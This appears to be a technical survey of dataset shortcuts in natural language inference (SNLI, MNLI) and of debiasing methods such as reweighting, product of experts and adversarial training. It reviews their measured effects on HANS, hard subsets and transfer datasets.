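# Debiasing natural language inference models for one challenge set: effects on other challenge sets, datasets and domains

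## Natural language inference, dataset shortcuts and challenge sets

Natural language inference (NLI), also known as recognising textual entailment, is the task of judging whether one short text, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. A model labels each pair as entailment if the hypothesis is true given the premise, contradiction if it is false, and neutral if the premise does not settle whether it is true. Researchers use NLI as a benchmark for language understanding because the output is a single label, but choosing the right one can require understanding negation, quantifiers, word meaning and everyday facts.

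Models trained on the two largest NLI datasets score well on held-out items from the same datasets. Part of that success comes from shortcuts, surface features that predict the label in the training data without determining it. Researchers test for a shortcut with a challenge set, a collection of items that a model relying on the shortcut gets wrong. They have also developed debiasing methods, which train a model to rely less on a given shortcut. Debiasing usually raises the score on the matching challenge set, but its effect on other tests varies considerably between studies.

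In this literature, "bias" means a statistical regularity of the kind just described, also called an annotation artefact, rather than social prejudice. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) draw this distinction explicitly in *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*. NLI datasets also contain stereotypes, but these require different tools. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) trained classifiers to look for artefacts, and looked for stereotypes by counting which words accompany terms for gender, race and age.

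### How crowd workers wrote SNLI and MNLI

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), which holds about 570,000 sentence pairs. About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk each read the caption of a photograph, without seeing the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one definitely false. The instructions included a worked example that illustrates the labels, with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field."

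| Label | Hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Entailment | There are animals outdoors. |
| Neutral | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. |
| Contradiction | The pets are sitting on a couch. |

Having workers caption a single photographed scene solved an old problem with the task, which was deciding whether two sentences describe the same event. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if they do, and the workers could assume that they did. For about a tenth of the pairs, four more workers independently chose a label. At least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of these pairs, and all five agreed for 58%.

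SNLI covers only photo captions, so Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, repeated the procedure with premises from ten genres, including telephone conversations, fiction, travel guides and government documents. The resulting dataset, MultiNLI (MNLI), has 433,000 pairs. The training data comes from only five of these genres. The "matched" test set covers the same five, and the "mismatched" test set covers the other five.

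Every worker wrote one hypothesis per label, so the three labels are almost equally common in both datasets. A system that always predicts the most frequent label is right on 34% to 36% of items, which is the chance level for the accuracies below.

### The shortcuts that the writing process leaves

A worker who has to produce thousands of false sentences quickly will settle into habits. The easiest way to contradict a caption is to negate it or to name an activity that rules it out. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, traced such habits by computing the pointwise mutual information between each word and each label,

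PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) · p(label) ) ],

which is positive when the word and the label occur together more often than they would if they were independent. Negation words (*nobody*, *no*, *never*, *nothing*) went with contradiction, as did *sleeping*, which is incompatible with almost anything that people do in photographs. Neutral hypotheses had added detail, such as *tall*, *sad*, *favorite* or a clause with *because*. Entailed ones replaced specific words by generic ones: *animal* for *dog*, *instrument* for *guitar*. The worked example in the SNLI instructions may have encouraged some of this, since it contains *animals*, *outdoors* and a purpose clause in exactly the places where the workers later used them.

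Individual cues can be very strong. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) report in *HypoNLI* that 99.7% of hypotheses beginning with *Nobody* are labelled contradiction in the SNLI training data, and 77.1% in MNLI. But no single word occurs often enough to matter much by itself, and Gururangan and colleagues conclude that workers used many different strategies. A model that exploits these cues has learned many small regularities.

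Sentence length is another cue. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine tokens, while 60% of the entailed ones have seven or fewer, probably because workers often made a true sentence by deleting words from the premise. Deletion also creates word overlap, the shortcut that matters most in the debiasing literature. Every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise for 8.8% of SNLI's entailed pairs, against 0.2% of the neutral and contradictory ones. For MNLI, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 training pairs with complete overlap that are labelled entailment and 261 that are not. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise that is missing from the hypothesis, so a model can fit them by learning a second shortcut about negation while still relying on overlap.

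Gururangan and colleagues point out that each pair is a correct example on its own, and that the problem is how the examples are distributed. There is no obvious better way to collect the data. Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020), in *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, tried two protocols in which workers only labelled automatically paired sentences, and neither produced training data that generalised better than examples written by workers. Replacing the workers with language models seems to make the problem worse. Proebsting and Poliak gave three such models the SNLI instructions, and ten well-chosen words were enough to classify more than 60% of the resulting hypotheses.

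### Hypothesis-only classifiers

The standard way to measure cues in the hypothesis is to train a classifier on the hypothesis alone. If the label depended on both the premise and the hypothesis, this classifier should do little better than chance. Three groups published the experiment in 2018. *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data* (Tsuchiya, 2018) used a Naive Bayes model on SNLI. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that counts words and word pairs. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) used a recurrent network. Later work has repeated the experiment with pretrained language models such as BERT and RoBERTa.

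| Classifier (hypothesis only) | SNLI | MNLI matched | MNLI mismatched | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent label | 34.3% | 35.4% | 35.2% | Gururangan and colleagues |
| fastText | 67.0% | 53.9% | 52.3% | Gururangan and colleagues |
| Recurrent network | 69.0% | 55.5% | 55.2% | Poliak and colleagues |
| BERT | 72% | – | – | Proebsting and Poliak |
| RoBERTa | – | – | 60.4% | Liu and colleagues, *An Empirical Study* |

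Some of these correct answers are lucky guesses. If a classifier could identify the label for a share *q* of the SNLI items and got the rest right at the chance rate of 34.3%, an accuracy of 67% would put *q* at about one half. The cues reveal a smaller share of the labels in MNLI than in SNLI, but nearly as large a share in MNLI's mismatched genres as in its matched ones, as expected if the cues come from the writing protocol and not from the topic.

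The problem is common in NLI data but not universal. Poliak and colleagues ran their classifier on ten datasets, and it did no better than always predicting the most frequent label on four whose hypotheses were not freely written by crowd workers. A recent dataset that also appears to avoid the problem is *SEA-NLI* (2026), which covers Southeast Asian cultures. Two 27-billion-parameter models that received only its hypotheses had F1 scores of 21 to 29, against 33.3 for random guessing. If those models were not trained on the dataset's own hypotheses, their low scores are weaker evidence than a low score from a classifier that was, because models learn such cues from labelled examples.

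A high hypothesis-only score can also be interpreted in more than one way. Some hypotheses are implausible whatever the premise, and a system that marks them as false is using world knowledge, which Poliak and colleagues regard as at least arguably legitimate. The score also shows only that the cues are available, and a challenge set is needed to test whether a model that receives both texts relies on them.

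### Two ways to build a challenge set

One method is to select items from an existing test set. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI and MNLI test sets into items that their fastText classifier labelled correctly without the premise ("easy") and items it got wrong ("hard"). They then tested ordinary NLI models, which receive both the premise and the hypothesis. On SNLI, the Decomposable Attention Model scored 92.4% on the easy items and 69.4% on the hard ones, and two stronger models also had gaps of over 20 points. These gaps show that models given both texts still rely partly on the hypothesis alone.

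Which items count as hard depends on the classifier used to select them. Liu and colleagues, in *HypoNLI*, instead collected word patterns that point to one label in at least 70% (MNLI) or 80% (SNLI) of their training occurrences, and kept as hard the test items whose patterns all point to a wrong label. In one such item, the premise describes a bare-chested man squeezing into a toilet seat, and the hypothesis begins "A gentleman with no chest hair". The correct label is entailment, but *no* points to contradiction and *his way* points to neutral. BERT scored 71.2% on this SNLI subset and 80.3% on the fastText-selected one. Hard subsets have the advantage of containing natural sentences and all three labels, but they still contain shortcuts. Once the contradictions containing *no* are removed, the word occurs mostly with the other two labels and becomes a cue for them.

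The other method is to write new items from templates. McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) this way to test three versions of the word-overlap shortcut. Each version is a special case of the one above it in the table. In each example, the shortcut predicts entailment, but the premise does not entail the hypothesis.

| Heuristic | A premise entails any hypothesis that… | Premise | Hypothesis |
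|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | uses only words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | is an unbroken run of words in the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | is a complete phrase in the premise's parse tree | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

McCoy and colleagues wrote ten templates for each heuristic, five on which it gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each of the 30 templates. They chose the vocabulary so that every noun could plausibly go with every verb, which prevents a model from using an absurd hypothesis as a clue to the label. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because neutral and contradiction were often hard to tell apart in these sentences. If a three-way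 model predicts either of those, the prediction counts as non-entailment.

Chance on HANS is 50%, which is also the score of a model that always answers "entailment". BERT with ordinary MNLI training scores close to this because it fails on most of the pairs where the heuristics are wrong. *UNMASK* (2026) reports an average of 52.4% over three training runs, while *An Empirical Study*, by Liu and colleagues, reports 63.8% for the same kind of model. Because these baselines differ so much, a HANS score means little unless it is compared with the baseline from the same study.

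Besides selecting or writing items for a challenge set, researchers can edit existing ones. In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) added a statement that is always true to MNLI items, which leaves the correct label unchanged. Adding "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which introduces the word *not*, lowered their strongest model's accuracy from 74.2% to 39.5%. Their word-overlap test, which adds "and true is true" instead, lowered the same model's accuracy to 47.2%. This test and HANS both concern word overlap, but they can catch different errors, because the added words reduce the hypothesis's overlap with the premise, whereas in HANS every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise.

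### Three comparisons after debiasing

Suppose that a researcher debiases a model for word overlap. HANS is then the targeted set, the challenge set that matches the shortcut, and a higher score there is what the method was meant to achieve. Whether anything was lost in exchange depends on three other comparisons, each between the debiased model and the same model after ordinary training:

1. In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on held-out data collected in the same way as the training data, such as the MNLI test sets for a model trained on MNLI.
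2. Accuracy on the other challenge sets covers shortcuts that the method did not target, for instance the hard subsets when the target was word overlap.
3. Transfer accuracy is accuracy, without further training, on NLI datasets collected in another way or from another domain.

A model can transfer poorly to another dataset even when its accuracy is similar across genres within the dataset it was trained on. Williams and colleagues trained ESIM, a recurrent model, on MNLI. It scored 72.3% on matched items and 72.1% on mismatched items, but only 60.7% on SNLI. The same architecture scored 86.7% on SNLI when trained on SNLI.

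Accuracy on a hard subset directly affects in-distribution accuracy because the subset is part of the test set. About 67% of SNLI test items are easy by the fastText criterion, so overall accuracy is roughly 0.67 × accuracy on easy items + 0.33 × accuracy on hard items. A method that gains two points on the hard items and loses one on the easy items leaves overall accuracy almost unchanged, and a larger loss on the easy items lowers it. HANS and the transfer datasets have no such link, because their examples are not part of the in-distribution test set.

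A model can therefore improve on one of the three comparisons and get worse on another. In *An Empirical Study*, Liu and colleagues debiased BERT by giving less weight to training pairs whose labels could be predicted from word-overlap features. Accuracy rose from 63.8% to 69.2% on HANS and from 83.5% to 84.2% on MNLI, but it fell from 73.9% to 70.6% on the pattern-based hard subset of MNLI, and the average over four transfer sets fell from 58.0 to 56.8. When they used the same method to target sentence length, MNLI accuracy dropped to 80.3%, the hard subset rose to 75.2%, and the transfer average was almost unchanged at 57.9. Which of the two models looks better therefore depends on whether they are compared on in-distribution accuracy or on the hard subset.

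The individual differences are small, and the hard subset has only 371 items. At an accuracy of 74%, each score has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so the fall of 3.3 points could be due to chance. The direction of the transfer result also varies between studies. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, tested their debiased models on 12 other NLI datasets and reported better transfer, as well as gains of up to 7.4 points on HANS and 4.8 points on the hard subset of SNLI.

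## How training against a known shortcut works

Most methods for debiasing an NLI model against a known shortcut follow one recipe. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, and He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, published it at about the same time as Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues. It has five steps:

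1. The researcher chooses a shortcut, such as word overlap.
2. A weak model, the bias-only model, learns to predict the labels of the training set from that shortcut alone.
3. The researcher freezes the bias-only model, so that its predictions no longer change.
4. The main model, often BERT, trains on the full premise and hypothesis, with a loss that takes the bias-only model's predictions into account.
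5. The researcher discards the bias-only model and uses the main model alone at test time.

Learning a pattern that the bias-only model already captures does little to reduce the main model's training loss, so training encourages the main model to learn other patterns. The method requires prior knowledge of the shortcut but no examples from the challenge set.

Two simpler remedies work badly. One is to delete the shortcut features from the input, but He and colleagues point out that deleting words can destroy a sentence's meaning, and that the problem is how the features relate to the label, not the features themselves. The other is to delete every training pair that the bias-only model gets right. When He and colleagues tried this, BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.5% to 65.5% using a hypothesis-only classifier to choose the pairs, and to 51.7% using a classifier built on overlap features.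 The model trained after the overlap-based deletion also rarely recognised entailment on HANS, probably because most of the remaining training pairs contradicted the overlap shortcut.

The design of the bias-only model depends on the shortcut. For cues in the hypothesis, a classifier that takes only the hypothesis as input is enough. For word overlap, Clark and colleagues used a linear classifier with five features: whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise, whether all its words appear in the premise, what share of them do, and two measures of the distance in meaning between the two sentences' words. They also constrained the classifier to give neutral and contradiction equal probability, so that it learned only to separate entailment from the other two labels.

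The bias-only model does not have to be frozen. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues train it at the same time as the main model, and stop its own loss from changing any parameters that the two share.

### Reweighting and the product of experts

Let *p* be the main model's probabilities for the three labels and *b* the bias-only model's, with *p_y* and *b_y* for the correct label. Ordinary training minimises −log *p_y*. Reweighting multiplies this loss by the probability that the bias-only model gives to the wrong labels:

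loss = −(1 − *b_y*) · log *p_y*.

Liu and colleagues divide each weight by the sum of the weights in its training batch, so hard pairs gain the weight that easy pairs lose. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues raise the weight to a power, (1 − *b_y*)^γ, and call the result Debiased Focal Loss. A γ of 0 gives ordinary training, and a γ of 1 gives reweighting. They set γ to 2, which turns a weight of 0.10 into 0.01.

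The product of experts (PoE) combines the predictions instead of scaling the loss:

*p̂* = softmax(log *p* + log *b*), loss = −log *p̂_y*.

This amounts to multiplying the two probabilities for each label and rescaling the products to sum to one. He et al. get the same formula by adding the two models' raw scores. They describe the main model as fitting the residual, the part of the label that the biased classifier does not explain.

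Clark and colleagues justify the product with Bayes' rule. Suppose that the shortcut features and everything else in the pair are independent once the label is known. Then

p(label | pair) ∝ p(label | everything else) · p(label | shortcut) / p(label).

The last factor drops out for MNLI because its labels are equally common. The bias-only model supplies the second factor, so the main model fits the data best by supplying the first, a prediction that doesn't use the shortcut. The independence assumption is strong, and Learned-Mixin, described below, is an attempt to relax it.

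### The gradient on a single training pair

Suppose the main model starts by giving each label a probability of one third. In ordinary training, the gradient on the correct label's logit (its score before the softmax) is *p_y* − 1, so its size is 0.67. Under PoE, the gradient is *p̂_y* − 1. Because *p* is uniform here, *p̂* equals *b*, and the gradient's size is 1 − *b_y*.

| Bias-only probability of the correct label | Ordinary gradient | Reweighting: weight | Reweighting: gradient | PoE gradient |
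|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.95 |

At this point both methods make the hard pair count 9.5 times as much as the easy one. A bias-only model that guesses uniformly leaves the PoE gradient unchanged, and one that is certain of the correct label reduces it to zero.

The methods diverge as the main model learns. Suppose it now gives the hard pair's correct label a probability of 0.90, and both models split the remaining probability equally between the wrong labels. The ordinary gradient has shrunk to 0.10 and the reweighted one to just under 0.10, but the PoE gradient is still 0.51 because *p̂_y* is only 0.49. PoE therefore keeps pushing the main model away from the shortcut long after it predicts the correct label, which can lead it to overcorrect.

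Reweighting has a different weakness, which Clark and colleagues showed with an artificial shortcut. They began each MNLI hypothesis with a token that almost always named one of the two wrong labels. A bias-only model can use the token to rule out one label but not to choose between the other two. It therefore gave the correct label a probability of about 0.5 on nearly every pair, which made the weights almost uniform. When the token was randomised at test time, a recurrent model scored 68.1% after ordinary training, 70.4% after reweighting and 77.3% after PoE. It scored 78.9% when trained with random tokens, which is the best result debiasing could be expected to reach.

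Papers sometimes use these names differently. Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, uses "product of experts" for a form of reweighting that gives a pair less weight as the bias-only model's highest probability rises, even if that probability is on the wrong label. A pair that the bias-only model gets confidently wrong therefore receives a small weight, whereas Clark and colleagues' formula would give it one of the largest.

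### Learned-Mixin

PoE relies on the bias-only model equally for every pair, which makes the main model overcorrect when it can detect where the shortcut is unreliable. Clark and colleagues built such a case. In 80% of the pairs, a token at the start of the hypothesis matched the label nine times out of ten. In the other 20%, that token was random. A second token, at the end of the hypothesis, marked which kind of pair it was, but the bias-only model used only the first token. On pairs marked as random, the PoE-trained main model gave the label the first token indicated an average probability of 22.5%, where an unbiased model would give a third. The main model had learned to subtract the bias-only model's expected contribution, and it still did so when used alone.

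Learned-Mixin lets the main model set how much the bias-only model counts for each pair:

*p̂* = softmax(log *p* + g(x) · log *b*), g(x) = softplus(*w* · *h*).

*h* is the main model's last hidden layer for the pair x, *w* is a vector learned in training, and softplus(z) = log(1 + e^z) keeps g positive, so the shortcut's predictions are never reversed. The formula is PoE when g is fixed at 1. In the artificial case, g was 0.00 for the pairs marked as random and averaged 1.91 for the rest, and the first token's label received 34.5%, close to the ideal third. Accuracy with randomised tokens was 75.8%, compared with 71.9% for PoE.

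This extra freedom lets the main model learn the shortcut itself and set g to zero everywhere, which turns the method back into ordinary training. Clark and colleagues saw g fall close to zero on some question-answering datasets. Their remedy, Learned-Mixin +H, penalizes the entropy of softmax(g(x) · log *b*), which is highest when the bias-only model has no influence. They had no suitable development data for tuning the strength of the penalty, so they tuned it on the test set, which makes the scores for Learned-Mixin +H optimistic.

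On HANS, the simplest method did best for BERT. The scores are averages over eight runs.

| Training of BERT | HANS | MNLI matched |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.4% | 84.2% |
| Reweighting | 69.2% | 83.5% |
| PoE | 67.9% | 83.0% |
| Learned-Mixin | 64.0% | 84.3% |
| Learned-Mixin +H | 66.2% | 84.0% |

Clark and colleagues noticed high variance between runs, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain. The HANS averages also combine gains with losses. Among the lexical-overlap items, PoE raised accuracy on non-entailed pairs from 49.0% to 81.3% but lowered it on entailed pairs from 96.3% to 53.7%.

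### Removing hypothesis information with an adversary

The other family of methods changes the main model's internal representation. It suits models that encode the premise and hypothesis separately, such as InferSent, a recurrent network that turns each sentence into a vector and passes both vectors to a classifier. An extra classifier, the adversary, receives only the hypothesis vector and learns to predict the label. A gradient reversal layer flips the sign of the adversary's gradient before it reaches the hypothesis encoder, so as the adversary learns to find label cues in the vector, the encoder learns to make those cues harder to find.

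Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, derive this method from a different objective. A model that had to predict the premise from the hypothesis and the label could not succeed by ignoring the premise. By Bayes' rule,

log p(P | H, y) = log p(y | P, H) + log p(P | H) − log p(y | H),

where P is the premise, H the hypothesis and y the label. They treat the middle term as constant, on the assumption that premises and hypotheses are paired at random if the label is ignored. The encoder then has to maximise log p(y | P, H) − α · log p(y | H). The first term is the ordinary objective, the second is the adversary's success, and α sets the balance.

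Their toy dataset shows the intended effect. One string entails another if both begin with the same letter, but in the training data every entailed hypothesis also ends in *c*. An ordinary model learned to rely on the *c* and scored 50% on test strings without it. The same model, trained against a strong enough adversary, learned the actual rule and scored 100%.

The adversary did less well on real data. With InferSent trained on SNLI, it lowered test accuracy from 84.2% to 83.6% and accuracy on the hard subset by 1.75 points from 68.0%. Accuracy on the hard subset should have risen, since removing hypothesis cues is meant to help there. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues suggest that the task requires some of the information that a hypothesis-only classifier uses, so removing it harms the full model. Their PoE version of InferSent, which removes nothing from the encoder, scored 7.4 points higher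 on the hard subset than the adversarial version.

The adversary may not remove much either. In *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference*, Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019) froze the hypothesis encoder after adversarial training and trained a new classifier on its vectors. The new classifier was nearly as accurate as an ordinary hypothesis-only model, so the encoder had learned to defeat one particular adversary while keeping most of the cues. Part of the difficulty is that InferSent's input word vectors stay fixed during training. Even an encoder with random weights passed on enough information from them for a classifier to reach 63.3% accuracy.

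Training against several adversaries removes more of the cues than training against one. Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training*, trained up to 20 adversaries at once, froze the encoder, and recorded the best accuracy among 20 new classifiers. With 2,048-dimensional vectors, this was 66% without an adversary, 62% with one and 53% with twenty. With 256-dimensional vectors, a single adversary lowered it from 65% to 44%. Larger vectors leave more room for the cues, but even with the smallest vectors, the new classifiers stayed above the chance level of about 34%.

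Clark and colleagues note that this approach does not carry over directly to shortcuts that involve more than one part of the input, such as word overlap.

### Matching the bias-only model to the shortcut

He et al. call their version of PoE DRiFt (Debias by Residual Fitting) and tested it with three bias-only models. The first was a BERT classifier that received only the hypothesis. The second received both sentences as bags of words, without word order. The third used handcrafted features, mainly the shared and unshared words and the degree of overlap, plus negation and the difference in length. They trained the debiased models on MNLI, then measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, for the non-entailed pairs in each part of HANS. A model that always answers "entailment" scores zero on this measure.

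| Bias-only model used to debias BERT | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 7.8 | 0.4 | 11.9 | 6.7 |
| Hypothesis only | 79.8 | 23.7 | 40.8 | 48.1 |
| Bag of words | 75.2 | 29.5 | 40.3 | 48.3 |
| Overlap features | 70.9 | 41.2 | 61.0 | 57.7 |

The overlap features helped most on average and by a wide margin on two of the three parts, but the hypothesis-only model helped more on lexical overlap. This is surprising because a model that is not given the premise cannot detect overlap. Chance may partly explain this, since BERT's scores on these items vary widely between training runs. The two weaker main models fit the expected pattern more closely. For the Decomposable Attention Model, the overlap features gave F1 scores of 27.1, 44.9 and 48.3 on the three parts, compared with 1.7, 5.5 and 8.4 for the hypothesis-only model.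 The overlap features also did better on all three parts with ESIM.

Liu and colleagues also found that the choice of bias-only model matters for BERT. The baseline scored 63.8% on HANS. PoE raised the score to 71.0% with an overlap model, left it at 63.8% with a hypothesis-only model, and lowered it to 59.5% with a model based on sentence length. Reweighting produced the same ranking.

A bias-only model can also capture more than the bias. The bag-of-words model scored 81.2% on SNLI by itself, which means it solved many pairs legitimately, and DRiFt then left the main model little training signal from them. The Decomposable Attention Model, which also ignores word order, fell from 85.3% to 62.6% on the SNLI test set. BERT, which can use more information, fell from 90.8% to 84.7%. With the hypothesis-only model, which scored 61.8% by itself, all three main models lost between 1.0 and 1.7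 points.

The method also depends on training pairs that contradict the shortcut or lack it. He et al. tested this by adding a label to the start of each SNLI hypothesis. When the added label was correct in nine out of ten training pairs, ordinary models lost about 20 points on test pairs with random added labels, while debiased models lost at most about 5. When the added label was correct in every training pair, debiasing could not help, because the bias-only model predicted every pair perfectly and so the main model received no gradient.

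### The shortcut in the debiased model's representations

A higher HANS score shows that the model's answers depend less on overlap, but not whether the model still represents overlap internally. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, tested this with probes, small classifiers trained on a frozen model's vectors. Their overlap probe used BERT's vector for a premise–hypothesis pair to predict whether every word of the hypothesis also appeared in the premise. Half of the pairs had this property, so random guessing would be right half the time.

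They measured how easily the probe could extract the answer, using a ratio called compression:

C = (bits needed to encode the answers by guessing) / (bits needed with the probe's help).

To compute the denominator, they trained the probe on growing portions of the data and added up its loss on each following portion. A probe that reaches a given accuracy with few examples therefore gets a higher C than one that needs more.

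For overlap on MNLI, C was 1.4 for a BERT with random weights, 1.9 for the pretrained model and 3.2 after ordinary NLI training. Debiasing raised C further, to between 3.6 and 4.9 depending on the method. The methods included PoE, Debiased Focal Loss and confidence regularisation, which softens the main model's training targets. Some used a small or undertrained BERT as the bias-only model instead of explicit overlap features. All the methods improved accuracy on the non-entailed HANS pairs. When Mendelson and Belinkov strengthened Debiased Focal Loss by raising γ from 1 to 4, overlap became easier to extract.

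They also correlated the gain on the challenge set with compression across methods, for seven combinations of shortcut and dataset. Six correlations were positive, between 0.29 and 0.76, and one, for negation words on MNLI, was −0.26. Each was calculated from only six to eight models, too few for any of them to reach significance at the 5% level on its own. The increase in compression is better supported than the correlation, but it also has exceptions. On SNLI, two of the debiased models had lower compression for overlap than the ordinary model and still did better on HANS.

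One possible explanation is that a model must detect overlap to discount it. PoE and reweighting base the loss on the answers and never penalise the main model for representing the shortcut, so the model can achieve a low loss by recognising high overlap and then looking for other evidence. Mendelson and Belinkov likewise do not regard the extra information as necessarily harmful. It seems to be specific to the shortcut, because when they probed the MNLI models for nine general linguistic properties, such as tense and subject number, the differences between the debiased and ordinary models were mostly smaller than the variation between runs.

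## Results on other challenge sets when one shortcut is targeted

Papers that introduce a debiasing method often test it on only one or two challenge sets. *Mind the Trade-off* (2020), for example, uses HANS and the hard subset of MNLI, which can show a gain on the targeted set but may miss losses on others. In preliminary trials for *An Empirical Study*, Liu and colleagues noticed that a method could raise the score on the challenge set it targeted and lower it on others. They therefore debiased the same model for three shortcuts, one at a time, and tested each version on a wider collection of sets.

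### The test suite of Liu and colleagues

The model was BERT-base, trained on MNLI. For the debiased versions, Liu and colleagues report scores on seven challenge sets.

| Challenge set | Pairs | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI hard subset | 3,200 | SNLI test pairs that a fastText classifier gets wrong from the hypothesis alone |
| MNLI hard subset | 371 | MNLI pairs whose hypotheses contain word patterns that point to a wrong label |
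| HANS | 30,000 | Template sentences that test the word-overlap shortcut |
| Compositional set | 650 | Pairs for which a classifier that sees words, but not their order, strongly favours a wrong label |
| Lexical inference | 9,900 | Pairs that differ in only a few words, such as a word and its opposite |
| Swapped pairs | 9,800 | MNLI pairs with the premise and hypothesis exchanged |
| Length mismatch | 9,800 | MNLI pairs with irrelevant text added to make the two sentences differ in length |

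If one sentence contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first, so a pair labelled contradiction should keep that label when the two sentences are swapped. Entailment isn't symmetric. "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors", but the reverse doesn't hold. For swapped entailment and neutral pairs, any answer except "contradiction" counts as correct.

Liu and colleagues also give each model a generalisation average, the mean of its scores on four NLI datasets it never trained on. These are RTE, SICK, SciTail (which draws on science exam questions) and a diagnostic set of sentences that test particular linguistic phenomena. The first three scores are accuracies and the fourth is a correlation coefficient, so a one-point change in the average isn't a one-percentage-point change in accuracy.

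The full suite also includes stress tests for word overlap, negation and spelling errors, but Liu and colleagues don't report results on these for the debiased models. Their results therefore don't show whether a model debiased for overlap does better when "and true is true" is added to the end of every hypothesis.

### Targeting overlap, hypothesis cues and length

Liu and colleagues used reweighting and product of experts (PoE) for each shortcut. The table gives the change from the baseline in points, with the targeted sets in bold. "Hypothesis" means cues in the hypothesis, which they call partial-input heuristics.

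| Test set | Baseline | Overlap: reweighting | Overlap: PoE | Hypothesis: reweighting | Hypothesis: PoE | Length: reweighting | Length: PoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI hard subset | 72.2 | −1.3 | −0.8 | **+0.4** | **−0.4** | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| MNLI hard subset | 73.9 | −3.3 | −3.8 | **+0.8** | **−0.9** | +1.3 | −0.6 |
| HANS | 63.8 | **+5.4** | **+7.2** | +1.9 | 0.0 | −6.9 | −4.3 |
| Compositional set | 65.4 | −0.6 | −1.2 | +1.7 | +3.5 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
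| Lexical inference | 85.6 | +1.4 | +2.2 | +0.4 | −0.6 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Swapped pairs | 82.6 | −0.8 | −0.9 | −0.6 | −0.3 | −1.3 | +1.1 |
| Length mismatch | 82.2 | +0.1 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −1.1 | **+0.4** | **+0.5** |
| Generalisation average | 58.0 | −1.2 | −1.4 | −0.5 | −1.3 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| MNLI | 83.5 | +0.7 | −0.7 | +0.8 | −0.2 | −3.2 | −2.6 |

The trade-off is clearest when word overlap is the targeted shortcut. PoE raised HANS by 7.2 points but lowered the MNLI hard subset by 3.8, the compositional set by 1.2, the generalisation average by 1.4 and MNLI by 0.7. Reweighting had much the same effects, except that MNLI accuracy rose slightly. The main gain outside HANS was on lexical inference, where PoE added 2.2 points. The hypotheses in that set repeat most of the premise, and many contradict it, so the overlap shortcut gives wrong answers there too, and the set is partly a second test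 of that shortcut.

Debiasing for hypothesis cues caused smaller losses and smaller gains. Reweighting improved five of the seven challenge sets, including HANS by 1.9 points, and no score fell by more than 0.6. But the gain of 0.8 points on the MNLI hard subset amounts to three pairs out of 371. PoE lowered the score on both of its targeted sets, although Liu and colleagues conclude that debiasing improved performance on the matching sets for all three shortcuts. One of the two targeted sets comes from SNLI, whereas the bias-only model learned its cues from MNLI. This mismatch may explain part of the weak result, but it can't explain the fall on the MNLI subset.

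Debiasing for hypothesis cues with PoE produced the largest gain on any untargeted set, 3.5 points on the compositional set. The classifier used to select this set also had individual hypothesis words as features, so some of the set's pairs are probably difficult for the same reason as those in the hard subsets. That would make a gain there less surprising.

The results for sentence length are the hardest to explain. Reweighting lowered accuracy by 3.2 points on MNLI and 6.9 on HANS, and PoE lowered it by 2.6 and 4.3, although the bias-only model was so weak that it should barely have affected training. Its only inputs were the lengths of the two sentences, their mean and their difference, and it was right on 41.3% of MNLI's mismatched items, 6.1 points better than always choosing the most frequent label. If it gives one pair's correct label a probability of 0.41 and another's 0.25, reweighting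 assigns the pairs weights of 0.59 and 0.75, which treats them almost equally. The hypothesis-only model was right on 60.4% of the same items, so it should have changed training much more, but MNLI accuracy moved by less than a point.

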